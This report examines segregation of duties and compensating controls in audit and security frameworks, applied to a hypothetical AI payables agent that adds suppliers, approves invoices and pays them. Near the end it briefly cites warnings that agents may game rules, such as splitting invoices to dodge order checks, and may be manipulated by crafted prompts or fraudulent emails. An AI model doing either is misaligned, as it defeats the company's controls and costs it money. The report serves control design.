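# Compensating controls for AI agents when duties cannot be segregated

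## Segregation of duties, its substitutes and AI agents

Segregation of duties divides the steps of a financial transaction among different people so that none of them controls the whole of it. Accountants name four functions that one person should not combine: authorising (approving a transaction), recording (entering it in the accounts), custody (holding an asset or having the power to move it) and reconciling (comparing two sets of records, such as the ledger and the bank statement, and explaining the differences). The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US public companies. Its staff's *An Audit of Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2009) explains that dividing these functions gives any one employee less opportunity to commit fraud or hide an error in the normal course of work.

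Williams (2026), in *The Small Business's Guide To Compensating Controls*, describes an ideal in which one person enters a supplier's bill, a second approves it, a third releases the payment and a fourth reviews what cleared the bank. Large organisations split the work further. The Office of the Washington State Auditor's *Segregation of Duties* (2019), a handbook for local governments, divides a single supplier payment among ten roles, with separate people keeping the list of suppliers, recording that the goods arrived, and printing and posting the cheques.

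When the same bookkeeper pays a firm's suppliers and reconciles its bank account, the reconciliation can miss both theft and honest mistakes. Suppose the bookkeeper sends $4,000 to a personal account and enters it in the ledger as a payment to a cleaning company. The bank statement and the ledger both show $4,000 going out, so the totals agree. Only the name on the receiving account would reveal the theft, and the one person who compares the two records has every reason to ignore it. If the bookkeeper instead mistook a reminder for a new invoice and paid the same bill twice, the second payment will probably look just as proper on the statement. PCAOB staff warn that a reconciliation may fail in its purpose when the person doing it also records transactions or has custody of the assets.

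A payables clerk who can also create suppliers in the accounting system can invent one, enter a personal bank account for it and approve its invoices. The Office of the Washington State Auditor describes a variation in which the clerk changes only the bank details of a genuine supplier, which is harder to spot because the name on the ledger is familiar and the goods may really have arrived.

Accountants classify controls by when they act. Under *Federal Internal Control Standards*, the US Government Accountability Office's (GAO) rules for federal agencies, a preventive control is meant to avoid an unintended event, and a detective control is meant to discover the event afterwards and correct it in time. GAO adds that a detective control's effectiveness depends on how quickly the correction is made, and asks managers to consider preventive controls first. Segregation of duties includes both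 kinds. Requiring one person to approve a bill before another can pay it is a preventive control, and having a third person reconcile the account at month-end is a detective one. GAO acknowledges that two employees acting together can defeat either kind.

### What small offices do instead

An office with one bookkeeper cannot divide the work four ways. The University of Florida's *Compensating Controls*, a page of advice for its departments, describes a typical case in which one employee accepts cash, records the deposit and reconciles the monthly reports. The university recommends that the head of the unit review the reconciliation or that another unit perform it, and some pairs of small units have swapped reconciliations. It calls such arrangements a "last resort" because they usually operate after the transaction is complete, when correcting a problem takes more effort than preventing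 it would have.

Guides for small offices call any substitute for segregation of duties a compensating control. The PCAOB staff prefer the term "alternative control" for a substitute that achieves the same objective as segregation in a different way. In audits of US public companies, "compensating control" has a narrower meaning, which concerns how severely an auditor judges a weakness. In these audits, the auditor has to test a substitute before accepting it under either name.

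The simplest substitute is for the owner to read the bank statement. Dean Dorton, an accounting firm, advises owners with a lone bookkeeper to receive the statement directly and unopened, and to go through the cleared cheques. Once the bookkeeper has handled the statement, it is no longer independent of the bookkeeper. The Minnesota Office of the State Auditor's *Small Entities* (2025) describes a stricter version for towns and small cities. Once a month, someone who does not write cheques, perhaps a council member, compares the bank's statement and cheque images with the list of claims that the council approved for payment. This can expose a cheque that nobody authorised, or one whose payee or amount was altered, because the reviewer works from the bank's record and the council's list rather than the bookkeeper's ledger. The Minnesota auditors recommend it because they sometimes find thefts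 in small offices that had no such oversight.

If the owner lacks the time or training to reconcile the account, an outside accountant can do it. The Washington handbook suggests hiring a contractor or exchanging services with a neighbouring local government. It defines a reviewer as independent if they have no access to the cash or deposits, and also requires them to understand which risks the review is meant to catch.

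Managers in somewhat larger offices rely on exception reports, which list transactions that broke a rule or crossed a threshold. The Washington handbook gives the example of a report of entries posted outside working hours. Exception reports save the manager from reading everything, but what they catch depends on their settings, as the PCAOB staff point out. If the threshold is $10,000, the report leaves out a payment of $9,900, and anyone who can change the threshold can keep every payment out of the report.

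Spot-checks do the same job for physical assets. In an example from the PCAOB guidance, an office-furniture company keeps key components in a locked storeroom, and the person in charge of them has access to both the storeroom and the inventory records. The purchasing manager therefore makes periodic spot-checks and reconciles the results to the inventory ledger and the general ledger. Access controls in the software prevent the storeroom keeper from changing the general ledger. The spot-checks are a detective control, but they would be much less useful without this preventive one, because the storeroom keeper could alter the record they rely on.

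This mixture is common, although compensating controls are usually described only as reviews of finished transactions. In the Washington handbook's plan for a one-person accounting department, the clerk processes invoices and prepares cheques, while an overseer examines the supporting documents, approves the invoices, and signs and posts the cheques, so no money leaves until the overseer has acted. Dean Dorton likewise recommends that the owner of a very small business sign the cheques or authorise payments by other means. The Office of the Washington State Auditor's *Think you're too small to segregate duties?* (2021) presents segregation as a matter of degree, with a small office separating the duties it can and filling the remaining gaps with oversight.

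### How an AI agent comes to hold several duties

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and carries out multi-step tasks using software tools, with little human input. *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026), by the accounting firm KPMG, lists an agent's parts as a model, a memory and a set of tools. Its example is an agent that performs a three-way match, the standard check that a supplier's invoice agrees with the purchase order and the record of goods received. In a longer chain, a coordinating agent assigns specialised agents to match the documents, research discrepancies and message the supplier, then routes the resolved invoice for final approval.

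Finance departments have for years used scripted bots, which are simpler than agents and follow a fixed sequence that a programmer wrote. A bot opens the invoice, copies the total, compares it with the order, and queues the invoice for a person if the two differ. If an invoice comes in $300 above the order, the bot queues it. An agent may instead search the correspondence, find that the buyer had agreed to a delivery charge, and approve the invoice. KPMG describes agentic workflows as able to adapt their strategy and actions in pursuit of a goal. Companies buy agents for that ability, but it also makes them harder to vouch for, because they have no equivalent of the bot's script, which a person can read to learn how the bot will handle the next invoice of the same kind.

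Accounting software recognises users by login, and each login carries a set of permissions. An agent that processes an invoice from receipt to payment without stopping needs permission for every step, and the quickest way to provide this is one login with all the permissions. Human users accumulate access for similar reasons. The Washington handbook mentions employees who receive full access while a new system is being introduced and never lose it, and software that offers only full access or none. Agents also often use a shared service account, a login that belongs to no named person. KPMG warns that this weakens the audit trail. If three agents use the same account, the log may not show which of them released a payment.

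Duties can also end up combined without anyone deciding to combine them. *Maximizing AI Investments While Maintaining Essential Controls Hinges on the CFO*, written by DeLoach for the consultancy Protiviti, says that AI programmes often consolidate roles, so that fewer people are responsible for more of the process. KPMG says that an agentic workflow can itself collapse traditionally separate roles into one process. Giving each step to a different agent does not necessarily separate the duties again, since agents that share a model can share its flaws.

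Agents are already common in finance, although the surveys are hard to reconcile. *Agentic AI is handling more finance work but can CFOs trust it* (Journal of Accountancy, February 2026) reports that 79% of chief financial officers said agentic tools handle at least a quarter of their accounting and finance workload, and 28% said at least half. These figures look high beside a survey of 183 finance leaders by the research firm Gartner (2025), in which only 59% used AI of any kind in mid-2025. Respondents may well define agents differently. On a narrower question, *Most midsized companies now use AI for financial planning, survey finds* (WICPA, 2026) reports that 34% of 431 finance leaders said they had fully integrated agents across financial planning and analysis, which does not usually involve making payments.

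Companies have probably been slower to give agents authority over money. PYMNTS's *CFOs That Already Love Gen AI Are Most Ready for Agentic Applications* reported on a 2025 survey in which no finance chief would give agents both unrestricted access to company data and permission to execute transactions, and only 8.3% would allow even moderate autonomy. Attitudes may have changed since then. *Finance Leaders Are Ready to Increase AI* (O'Bannon, July 2026) put the share of finance teams using some form of AI in accounts payable at 67%, but that figure includes tools that cannot make payments.

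### The payables agent

In a hypothetical company, one AI agent, the payables agent, has a login that lets it add suppliers, approve invoices and release payments. An invoice arrives by email from a firm the company has not used before. The agent creates a supplier record with the bank details on the invoice, matches the invoice to an order, approves it and sends the money. The accounting software writes the ledger entries as each step completes. Authorisation, recording and custody have all passed through one login, but the agent cannot reconcile the bank account.

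The payables agent makes 2,000 payments a month averaging $5,000, or $10 million a month. The company's materiality, the size at which a misstatement would matter to a reasonable user of its accounts, is $500,000. These numbers are also invented. A hundred average payments add up to materiality, which is one payment in 20 over a month or one in 240 over a year. With 21 working days in the month, the agent pays out about $476,000 a day, so an error that affected every payment would pass the threshold early on the second day.

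Some of the small-office substitutes carry over to this company largely unchanged in form. An outside accountant can reconcile its bank account, and a manager can read its exception reports, though reviewing 2,000 payments is a different task from a council member's review of a few dozen cheques. Other substitutes assume that the worker is human. The Washington handbook recommends compulsory annual leave, during which a colleague does the absent person's work and may notice irregularities, as well as background checks, insurance bonds against dishonesty, and attention to changes in an employee's lifestyle. None of these has an obvious counterpart for an agent. A report of entries posted outside working hours is also of little use when the agent routinely works all night.

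The justification for using substitutes also changes. GAO allows them where segregation is not practical "because of limited personnel or other factors", and the University of Florida would rule them out wherever there are enough staff to separate the duties. Unlike a town with only one clerk, the company with the payables agent could issue three logins instead of one without hiring anybody. It might then have to decide who or what uses each login, and it would lose some of the speed for which it bought the agent. It is unclear whether a fallback designed for understaffed offices suits a process run by software.

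## What auditors and control frameworks require before accepting a substitute

US public companies report each year on whether their internal control over financial reporting is effective, and at many of them the outside auditor gives a separate opinion on it. The PCAOB's *AS 2201* sets the rules for that opinion. A control deficiency is a gap in the design or operation of a control that keeps it from preventing or detecting misstatements in time. It becomes a material weakness if, alone or together with other deficiencies, it leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement will not be prevented or detected. A single material weakness makes the company's internal control over financial reporting ineffective, even if its accounts are correct.

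A company that lets one clerk or one agent handle a whole payment can therefore defend itself by showing either that another control serves the same purpose as segregating duties or that the lack of segregation could not lead to a material misstatement.

### Testing an alternative control

Under paragraph .41, auditors choose which controls to test based on whether they address the risk of misstatement, regardless of how the company labels them. A detective control can qualify as readily as a preventive one if it works in time.

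Under paragraph .42, the auditor first evaluates design by asking whether the control would prevent or detect errors and fraud large enough to matter if people with the necessary authority and competence carried it out as prescribed. According to a note to the paragraph, smaller companies may have too few accounting staff to segregate duties and may adopt alternative controls, which the auditor should evaluate for effectiveness. The note gives small companies only as an example, and under paragraph .13 a larger company with simple operations may also meet its control objectives in its own way. This wording does not exclude the company with the payables agent, although a shortage of staff is the only reason the note gives for going without segregation.

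Suppose that company relies on its financial controller to read a monthly list of payments above $10,000. The agent's payments average $5,000, so most of them probably won't be on the list. The agent could pay an invented supplier $4,000 at a time without the controller seeing any of the payments, so the control is poorly designed even if the controller reads the list carefully.

A well-designed control must also work in practice. Under paragraph .44, the auditor determines whether the control operates as designed and whether the person performing it has the authority and competence to do so effectively. A junior clerk who spots an odd payment but can neither get an explanation for it nor stop the next one probably lacks that authority. If the company uses an outside firm for some of its financial reporting, the auditor may consider the combined competence of the firm and the company's own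 staff.

The PCAOB wrote this paragraph with people in mind. Under paragraph .47, auditors should generally expect a lower risk of failure from controls that software performs if the company has effective IT general controls, such as controls over who can access or change its systems. That expectation suits a scripted bot better than an agent, which may handle two similar invoices differently. AS 2201 has no separate category for agents.

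Paragraph .50 ranks four ways of testing a control by the strength of the evidence they usually produce. The weakest is inquiry, in which the auditor asks the controller whether the monthly review takes place. Observation is somewhat better, but watching the controller work through one report reveals little about the other eleven. The third is inspection of past reports, the controller's notes and any replies from suppliers. The strongest is reperformance, in which the auditor repeats the control independently. Here the auditor would apply the controller's rule to the original payment data, compare the resulting list with the controller's, and follow up the same items.

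Auditors can never conclude from inquiry alone that a control is effective. Small companies often keep fewer formal records, and their auditors may combine inquiry with observation, informal documents or reperformance. A manager's signature on a report is weak evidence of what the manager did with it, and PCAOB inspectors have often faulted auditors' testing of management reviews.

The auditor needs more evidence that a control works when the risk is higher. Paragraph .47 lists changes in the volume or nature of transactions among the factors that can raise the risk, and a company that has just handed its payables to an agent may well have changed both. A clean record from the agent does not replace that evidence. In their 2009 guidance for auditors of smaller companies, the PCAOB staff say that an auditor cannot infer that a control works from the absence of misstatements in the accounts.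 If the agent makes no mistakes for six months, the monthly review has had no errors to catch, so those months don't show whether it would catch one.

The opinion also concerns one date, usually the end of the financial year. Under paragraph .53, a company may replace a weak control during the year, and for this opinion the auditor can ignore the old control if the new one has run long enough to test. A company that introduced a daily independent check on its agent in September could therefore receive a favourable opinion on its controls for 31 December, even though the agent had made eight months of payments without that check. Those payments still matter to the audit of the accounts.

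These provisions are current. An amended version of AS 2201 takes effect on 15 December 2026, but it changes only paragraph .09, on planning, and adds paragraph .99.

### When the objective has not been met

When an alternative control meets the objective of segregating duties, the lack of segregation is not a deficiency. A compensating control, as the PCAOB uses the term, matters only after the auditor has found a deficiency and is deciding how serious it is. It can keep the deficiency from counting as a material weakness, but the deficiency remains and the auditor still has to report it to management in writing.

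For the payables agent, an alternative control might be an outside accountant who checks every payment the next morning against the order and the record of goods received, and telephones new suppliers to confirm their bank details. If this works reliably, it should expose an invented supplier or a bill paid twice. A finance director who compares each month's supplier payments with the budget would not notice one false invoice for $4,000, so that comparison cannot meet the objective. It might still stop false invoices from adding up to a material sum, so an auditor could consider it as a compensating control.

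Under paragraphs .62 to .67, the auditor judges severity by whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will miss a misstatement and by how large that misstatement could be. Severity does not depend on whether a misstatement has occurred, and the auditor need not express the possibility as a percentage. Relevant factors include how vulnerable the asset is to loss or fraud, how the deficiency interacts with others, and the total value of the transactions exposed to it. Several deficiencies affecting the same account can together amount to a material weakness even if each would be tolerable alone.

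Cash is among a company's most vulnerable assets, and the payables agent sends out $120 million of it a year, which is 240 times materiality. An error rate of less than half a percent of those payments by value would be material over a year, although the PCAOB notes that a small misstatement is often more probable than a large one. Without a compensating control, an auditor would find it hard to call this gap minor.

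### How precise a compensating control must be

Under paragraph .68, a compensating control reduces the severity of a deficiency only if it is precise enough to prevent or detect a misstatement that could be material. A control's precision is the size of the smallest error it can reliably catch.

Suppose the finance director investigates only when a month's supplier payments differ from the budget by at least $50,000, a tenth of the company's $500,000 materiality. False invoices totalling $45,000 a month, or nine average payments out of 2,000, would never prompt an investigation. Over a year they come to $540,000, which exceeds materiality, so the review fails the test even if the director performs it perfectly every month.

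Lowering the threshold to $40,000 solves the problem only if the director compares a single total, because twelve monthly differences just below it then add up to less than $480,000. If the budget has ten lines and the threshold applies to each, almost $400,000 could go unexplained in one month. Keeping the combined differences across ten lines within materiality for a year would require a threshold of about $4,160, which is less than the average payment.

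Differences from budget can also cancel out. If genuine purchases come in $60,000 below budget, $100,000 of false invoices appears as an overrun of only $40,000. A running total for the year would reveal a steady loss of $45,000 a month, because the total would reach $90,000 by the end of February and the director would investigate, but it would not reveal false invoices offset by underspending.

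These calculations assume that all the errors are in the same direction and that no other control catches them. Honest mistakes may partly offset one another, but a fraudster who knows the threshold can stay below it. The company's bank reconciliation would probably not catch the false payments, because each one would match in the bank's records and the ledger.

The test also concerns the accounts, not every loss a company might care about. A fraud of $300,000 a year would fall below materiality, so a control too coarse to detect it might still satisfy the auditor. A company that wants to catch losses of that size needs a more precise control than its auditor requires.

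### What the PCAOB staff advise for small companies

The PCAOB staff's 2009 guidance covers substitutes in more detail in a chapter on segregation of duties and alternative controls. The guidance is not binding, and it refers to AS 2201 by its former name, Auditing Standard No. 5. The staff suggest that the auditor and the company identify any problem with segregation early, so that the auditor has time to plan suitable tests.

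The chapter covers two of the substitutes common in small offices, outside help and reviews by managers. If a senior manager's review is precise enough to address the risk, the auditor may test it instead of the lower-level controls weakened by the lack of segregation. But senior managers may be able to override other people's controls, so the staff consider controls over such overrides particularly important when managers do the reviewing.

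In the staff's example of the office-furniture company, whose storeroom keeper also has access to the inventory records, the auditor watches the year-end stock count, which covers the storeroom's components. The auditor also inspects the paperwork and ledger reconciliations for some of the purchasing manager's spot-checks, and traces any discrepancy to see whether the company resolved it properly. Finally, the auditor evaluates the preventive access controls that keep the storeroom keeper out of the general ledger, so the example gives little support to relying on detective checks alone.

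In another example, senior managers at a company with a small finance department look for errors using reports from the accounting software. The auditor first establishes that these managers have no incompatible duties that would impair their ability to detect misstatements. The reports matter too, since a manager working from an incomplete report may miss an error. In this case, the software's vendor programmed the reports and the company cannot alter them. At the company with the payables agent, an auditor would want to know who can change the reports the finance director reads, and whether the agent's login allows it to do so.

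### Companies whose auditors may never test the substitute

Only some companies face this examination. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the management of a public company to assess its controls, and it originally required an auditor's opinion on them too. In 2010 Congress exempted the smallest listed companies from the auditor's opinion, broadly those with less than $75 million of shares held by the public. In 2012 it exempted many newly listed companies for up to about five years, and in 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission exempted many companies with annual revenue below $100 million. The requirement does not apply to private companies.

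The company with the payables agent pays its suppliers $120 million a year, so its revenue is probably above $100 million. If its shares are listed, whether it needs an auditor's opinion would depend mainly on the value of those shares and how recently it went public.

At an exempt company, perhaps nobody outside management will test the substitute. An auditor still examines the accounts, but PCAOB staff observed in 2009 that audits of smaller companies had traditionally focused on the figures, with little or no testing of controls. For example, the auditor might confirm a debt directly with the lender and learn nothing about how the company controls its borrowing.

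Ge and McVay (2005), in *The Disclosure of Material Weaknesses in Internal Control after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, studied 261 companies that had disclosed at least one material weakness and found that poor segregation of duties was a recurring problem. The usual cause was that the company had committed too few resources to accounting controls. Because every company in the sample had disclosed a weakness, the study does not show what share of all small companies segregate duties poorly. It also predates the exemptions and AI agents. A lack of resources better explains the problem at a firm with one bookkeeper than at a firm that has chosen to give one agent three jobs.

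### Prevention first in the federal standards

AS 2201 leaves companies free to rely on detective controls. By contrast, GAO says the 2025 revision of its *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government*, known as the Green Book, puts new emphasis on prevention. The revision replaced the 2014 edition and applies to federal executive agencies from the 2026 fiscal year. Other organisations may adopt it.

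In paragraph 10.12, GAO prefers preventive controls because they generally use resources most efficiently and work well against fraud and improper payments. Managers turn next to detective controls and may use both types for the same risk. Higher risks need stronger controls.

Paragraph 10.13 covers what GAO calls "rare situations", in which managers conclude that a preventive control would be better but cannot implement it. They must then strengthen and speed up their detective controls, and may also speed up their wider monitoring. For the payables agent, this could mean replacing a month-end review with a weekly or daily one and giving the reviewer more information.

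GAO names three things that determine a control's precision:

- **Level of aggregation.** A check on individual payments or suppliers is generally more precise than a check on a total.
- **Consistency and timing.** A review that takes place promptly every month is generally more precise than one that takes place when the director has a free afternoon.
- **Correlation to the business process.** A control directly related to the process is more likely to catch an error than one with only an indirect connection.

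The finance director's budget comparison scores poorly on aggregation because it uses a total, and on correlation because a budget doesn't show whether a supplier exists. Telephoning each new supplier to confirm its bank details does better on both. GAO ties the required precision to the organisation's risk tolerance for the objective, so a federal agency might need to catch errors far smaller than those material to its accounts.

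Under GAO's paragraphs 10.21 to 10.23, managers should design alternative controls where segregation is not practical. Limited personnel or "other factors" can make it impractical, but GAO does not define those other factors. An agency might argue that dividing an agent's duties would make it too slow or too expensive to be worth having. That argument is hard to reconcile with paragraph 10.13, which requires that managers be unable to implement the preventive control. An organisation that could easily issue separate logins does not meet that condition, although it may have reasons for thinking segregation impractical.

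This part of the Green Book mentions AI only briefly, in a footnote. If an organisation relies on AI to inform or carry out decisions, GAO tells it to design controls over the risks in the AI's data sources and data processing. The footnote does not address whether an AI system may hold incompatible duties. The Committee of Sponsoring Organizations, whose framework GAO adapted for the Green Book, issued separate guidance on generative AI in 2026.

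### Stricter reasons in the card industry, looser ones at NIST

Organisations that handle payment-card data follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (PCI DSS, 2024). It covers card data, so it would not govern the payables agent's transfers to suppliers, but its rules on substitutes are unusually explicit and make a useful comparison. The June 2024 text, version 4.0.1, still appeared to be current in July 2026, when the council mapped it to another security framework, according to the list of posts in *Just Published* (Malone, 2026).

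An organisation may use a compensating control only if a legitimate, documented technical or business constraint keeps it from meeting a requirement as written. *All About INFI*, a presentation by O’Connor and Bloomfield, two of the council's managers, rules out poor planning and business convenience to please customers as reasons. The substitute must match the intent and rigour of the original requirement and provide a similar level of defence. It must also deal with any extra risk that departing from the requirement creates.

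The substitute must also go "above and beyond" the other requirements. In the PCI Security Standards Council's example, an organisation that fails to encrypt administrators' passwords sent across a network cannot compensate by citing its rules on complex passwords. It already has to follow those rules, and they do not stop someone from intercepting an unencrypted password. By the same reasoning, a company could not offset its agent's combined duties by citing a bank reconciliation that it would have performed anyway, especially one that cannot detect an invented supplier.

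In another of the council's examples, a vendor has not yet released a fix for a software flaw. The organisation isolates the affected part of its network, restricts which devices can reach the vulnerable connection and monitors all traffic to it. As in the PCAOB's storeroom example, the substitute combines prevention and detection.

A compensating control cannot make up for a past failure, such as a task the organisation skipped two quarters ago. The organisation completes a worksheet that records the constraint, the objective, the added risk, how it tested the control and how it will maintain it. An assessor re-examines the control at each annual assessment.

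Organisations that could meet a requirement but prefer another method must use the separate "customized approach". The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach* (June 2026) describes this approach as suited to organisations with mature risk management. Organisations using it must analyse the specific risk, test their own control and keep evidence that it continues to work. Some requirements are not open to this approach. Whether an organisation uses a compensating control or the customized approach, an assessor who helped to design or implement a control may not assess it.

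This distinction matters for the payables agent because the company chose to give it a single login. If the council's logic applied to supplier payments, the company probably could not claim a compensating control and would have to justify its design from scratch, with more evidence. None of the accounting rules makes this distinction so sharply.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards for US federal information systems, accepts a wider range of reasons. Its *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* allows an organisation to replace a standard control that is technically infeasible, not cost-effective or harmful to its mission or business. A company that valued its agent's speed could plausibly cite cost or business harm. It would still have to assess and accept the remaining risk, and explain in writing why it could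 not implement the original control and how the substitute meets the requirement. The substitute must provide equivalent or comparable protection, and NIST warns organisations against using substitutes to avoid requirements.

NIST and the card industry both use "compensating control" to mean a control that provides about the same protection as the original. This is closer to what the PCAOB staff call an alternative control. A security team may therefore call a control compensating to mean that it has closed the gap, while the company's auditor would take the word to suggest that the gap is still open.

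For small organisations that cannot separate duties, NIST suggests more frequent auditing, role-specific training or stronger personnel screening. Only the auditing applies easily to an agent. NIST's control baselines date from 2020, and an August 2025 update to the related catalogue of controls left them unchanged, according to NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls*. More specific advice may follow, since NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* proposes adapted sets of controls for single agents and groups of agents. Their stated aim is to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, which overlaps only partly with the aims of segregation of duties.

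### Conditions the frameworks share

The frameworks disagree most about when an organisation may use a substitute at all. They have more in common on what the substitute must do:

- It addresses the same risk as the missing control.
- It is strong enough for that risk, whether the measure is materiality, risk tolerance or the protection that the original control would have given.
- It operates consistently, and the organisation checks that it still works when circumstances change.
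- Evidence beyond the organisation's own assurance shows what the control is and how well it performs.

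## The case that existing compensating controls are enough for agents

On this view, a company can let one agent add suppliers, approve invoices and release payments if someone else checks the results well enough. No auditor, standard-setter or company appears to have defended this position explicitly, though several come close. It is best treated as a permissible reading of the US audit standard.

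A defender of existing controls could claim that later checks fully meet the objective of segregation. This would make them an alternative control in the PCAOB's terms and leave no deficiency to report. A more modest claim is that a deficiency exists, but the checks are precise enough to keep it from counting as a material weakness.

### The argument from control objectives

In payables, for example, companies segregate duties to ensure that each payment goes to a genuine supplier, once, in the right amount, for something they ordered and received, and that the ledger shows it. None of these goals is defined by how many people or logins take part. Auditors select controls by the risk they address rather than by their label, so a company that achieves these goals through daily checks has arguably fulfilled the purpose of segregation.

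Two other parts of AS 2201 also support the argument. Under paragraph .40, the PCAOB does not require auditors to test redundant controls unless redundancy is itself an objective, so an auditor satisfied with the checks need not look for segregation as well. A note to paragraph .48 adds that a control can be effective without working perfectly every time, so the checks could miss an occasional payment, as segregated human teams also do, and still be effective.

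The standard's references to "persons" concern whoever operates a control, so they are less of an obstacle than they seem. Here the agent does the work being checked and accountants follow up on what the checks find, so it is the accountants who need authority and competence.

Mainstream accounting software already allows this kind of substitution. Microsoft's *Set up segregation of duties* explains how a company can record the risk when one user or role performs two conflicting duties, along with its mitigation, such as more detailed reviews or a monthly review by a manager. Substitution is therefore routine, but that doesn't prove a monthly review would be enough for the payables agent.

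The argument depends on how the company words its objective. If its policy is that no single login may both create and pay a supplier, later checking cannot satisfy it. The PCAOB also warns, in paragraph .11 of AS 2201, that controls are usually more likely to miss fraud than error. The payables agent need not be dishonest to take part in a fraud, since an outsider might email it a convincing invoice. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (Emett, 2026), guidance for the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations (COSO), includes synthetic records and manipulation through crafted prompts among the new routes to fraud. The argument works best under AS 2201, because GAO and the card industry both restrict the reasons for using a substitute control.

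### Checking every payment

A person reviewing 2,000 payments a month would probably check a sample, but a program can check them all. The Federal RPA Community of Practice's *Creating a Robust Controls System for RPA Programs* (2020), a guide by a network of US government automation staff, describes an employee who has time to audit only 10% of transactions. A bot running around the clock might audit all of them and send any that break a rule to a person.

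The gain can be large. Suppose nine of the month's 2,000 payments are false, as in the earlier example of $45,000 in false invoices. A random sample of 200 would miss all nine about 39% of the time, and on average would contain fewer than one of them. A check of all 2,000 includes the nine but still has to detect them. A program that checks every payment but detects one false invoice in ten will find, on average, only as many as a perfect examiner who reads a random tenth of the payments.

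Much therefore depends on the tests and the records behind them. *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* (2026), a guide from the consultancy Uniqus, charts a payables process with a three-way match, a duplicate check and a payment approval. Mismatched invoices go to a queue for human review. The payables agent performs both the match and the approval itself, so the company has to repeat the important tests somewhere the agent cannot reach.

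Suppose that every evening a conventional program with fixed rules, and no AI model in it, downloads the bank's own list of the day's payments. There are about 95. The program applies four tests:

1. The ledger and the bank's list show the same payments, with the same amounts and receiving accounts.
2. Each payment traces to an order that an employee placed and a delivery that the warehouse logged. The agent can read these records but not change them.
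3. The receiving account appears in a separate register of suppliers' bank details. A member of the finance staff compiles the register by telephoning suppliers, using numbers that did not come from their invoices.
4. The payment does not take the total paid against an order above the order's value.

An accountant investigates every failure the next morning and has the authority to suspend the agent. Once a month, the accountant compares the ledger with suppliers' statements and the warehouse's list of unbilled deliveries.

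A $4,000 invoice from an invented supplier would pass the first test but fail the second and third. If the agent accepted a fraudulent change to a real supplier's bank details, only the register would expose it. A bill paid twice would normally fail the fourth test. The evening tests start from payments, so they would all miss an invoice that the agent never recorded. The monthly comparison is there to find such invoices. Uniqus describes a related problem in which the agent matches receipts at the wrong time, which can distort the company's estimate of what it owes at the end of a period.

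Services are harder to check than goods. A cleaning contract produces no warehouse record, so someone in the office would have to confirm the work for the second test. If the cleaners bill for twelve visits after making ten, and the office manager confirms the invoice from memory, the payment could pass all four tests.

Even so, these checks are much stronger than the finance director's budget comparison, because they can catch a single bad payment. They also run after one day's payments, which on average total slightly less than materiality, rather than after a month's.

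The telephone calls complicate the case for relying on later checks. At about the same cost, the company could make each call before it first pays the supplier. That would be a preventive control, and the agent would no longer have sole charge of adding suppliers.

In an illustrative case from the COSO guidance, a detective control works much as this view expects. An AI process estimated a company's unpaid expenses from past invoices, and when one supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the process stopped recording the monthly expense. According to Emett, the month-end comparison of expected and actual figures caught the omission. The omission still prolonged the closing of the accounts and contributed to an adjustment the next month, and the team then added alerts earlier in the process. The error involved only a ledger entry, so the company had no money to recover.

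Emett also distinguishes between managers who rely on an AI system's output as evidence for a control and those who have someone repeat its work on all or some of the items. The second group may need less evidence about the AI system itself. The company could argue that it belongs in the second group, because its evening tests use the bank's and the warehouse's records. But in Emett's example the AI system only suggests matches and a person approves them, while the payables agent has already sent the money by the time the evening tests run.

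### The precedent of scripted bots

Companies combined duties in software well before they had agents, using scripted bots in what is called robotic process automation (RPA). *Building Bot Boundaries*, an article by Struthers-Kennedy and Poulikakos for the consultancy Protiviti, reports that companies frequently merged several activities into one automated process to save effort, and that some discovered only later that they had created a segregation conflict. The Federal RPA Community of Practice noted that agencies could program bots to carry out transactions or authorisations worth millions or even billions of dollars. It still considered bots less risky than human users "from a strict compliance standpoint", because they do only what their programmers tell them to.

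COSO's advice on bots, *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Robotic Process Automation* (Eulerich, Gruene and Wood, 2024), sets out fourteen requirements, drawn from research that included interviews with auditors and IT specialists. Most of them concern the program rather than its individual transactions. A company should keep an inventory of bots that run unattended, restrict access to their code, and test and approve every change. It should log what each bot does in enough detail for an auditor to retrace and reproduce it, and set alerts for runs that depart from the schedule. It should also test regularly that the bots still work properly.

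Eulerich and colleagues call for segregation of duties between the people who develop and test a bot and those who can move it into live use. They also tell companies to verify that bots do not weaken or bypass vital controls. They do not address whether one bot may approve an invoice and then pay it. A defender of the payables agent can cite this omission, though it does not amount to approval.

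Other advice from the period is less helpful to the defender. Hajjar and Clapman's *Managing Bots*, also written for Protiviti, looks for conflicts through the person who owns the bot. It describes conflicts between a bot's access and its owner's, and between two bots with the same owner. By that reasoning, a company would have a conflict if one person owned a bot that approved invoices and a second bot that paid them, and merging the two bots would be unlikely to remove the conflict.

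The precedent is also weak because controls over bots depend on the rules staying fixed. As long as nobody changes a bot's code or the systems it uses, one test can cover thousands of payments. Emett contrasts this static logic with generative AI, whose outputs are probabilistic and whose behaviour can shift when the data change or a vendor updates the model. In its newer guidance, COSO therefore tells companies to treat AI outputs as claims that need validation.

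An agent's errors may also be less predictable than a bot's. A bot that misreads one supplier's invoice layout will probably misread every invoice in that layout, so an accountant who finds the first exception can find the rest. An agent might misread one in fifty of those invoices for no obvious reason.

A defender of existing controls has a good reply, because the evening tests do not depend on predicting the agent. A payment to an account outside the register fails the third test whether the cause was a fixed rule, a misreading or a fraudulent email. Inventories, logs and change control still matter for agents, but the company has to rely more on checks of finished payments than it did with bots. Fixed tests are weakest against errors that nobody anticipated. KPMG warns that agents may exploit loopholes to complete a task efficiently. For example, if the company let small invoices through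 without an order, an agent might split a large invoice into several small ones.

Organisations did not always run their controls over bots well, as one federal example shows. The GSA Office of Inspector General's *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024) examined bots at the General Services Administration, which had 119 in use by December 2022. The agency's policy required baseline monitoring to flag any bot that handled more data than it should, weekly reviews of the activity logs, and an annual review of each bot. The programme never developed the monitoring or completed the annual reviews, and the employees who were supposed to read the logs never received access to them.

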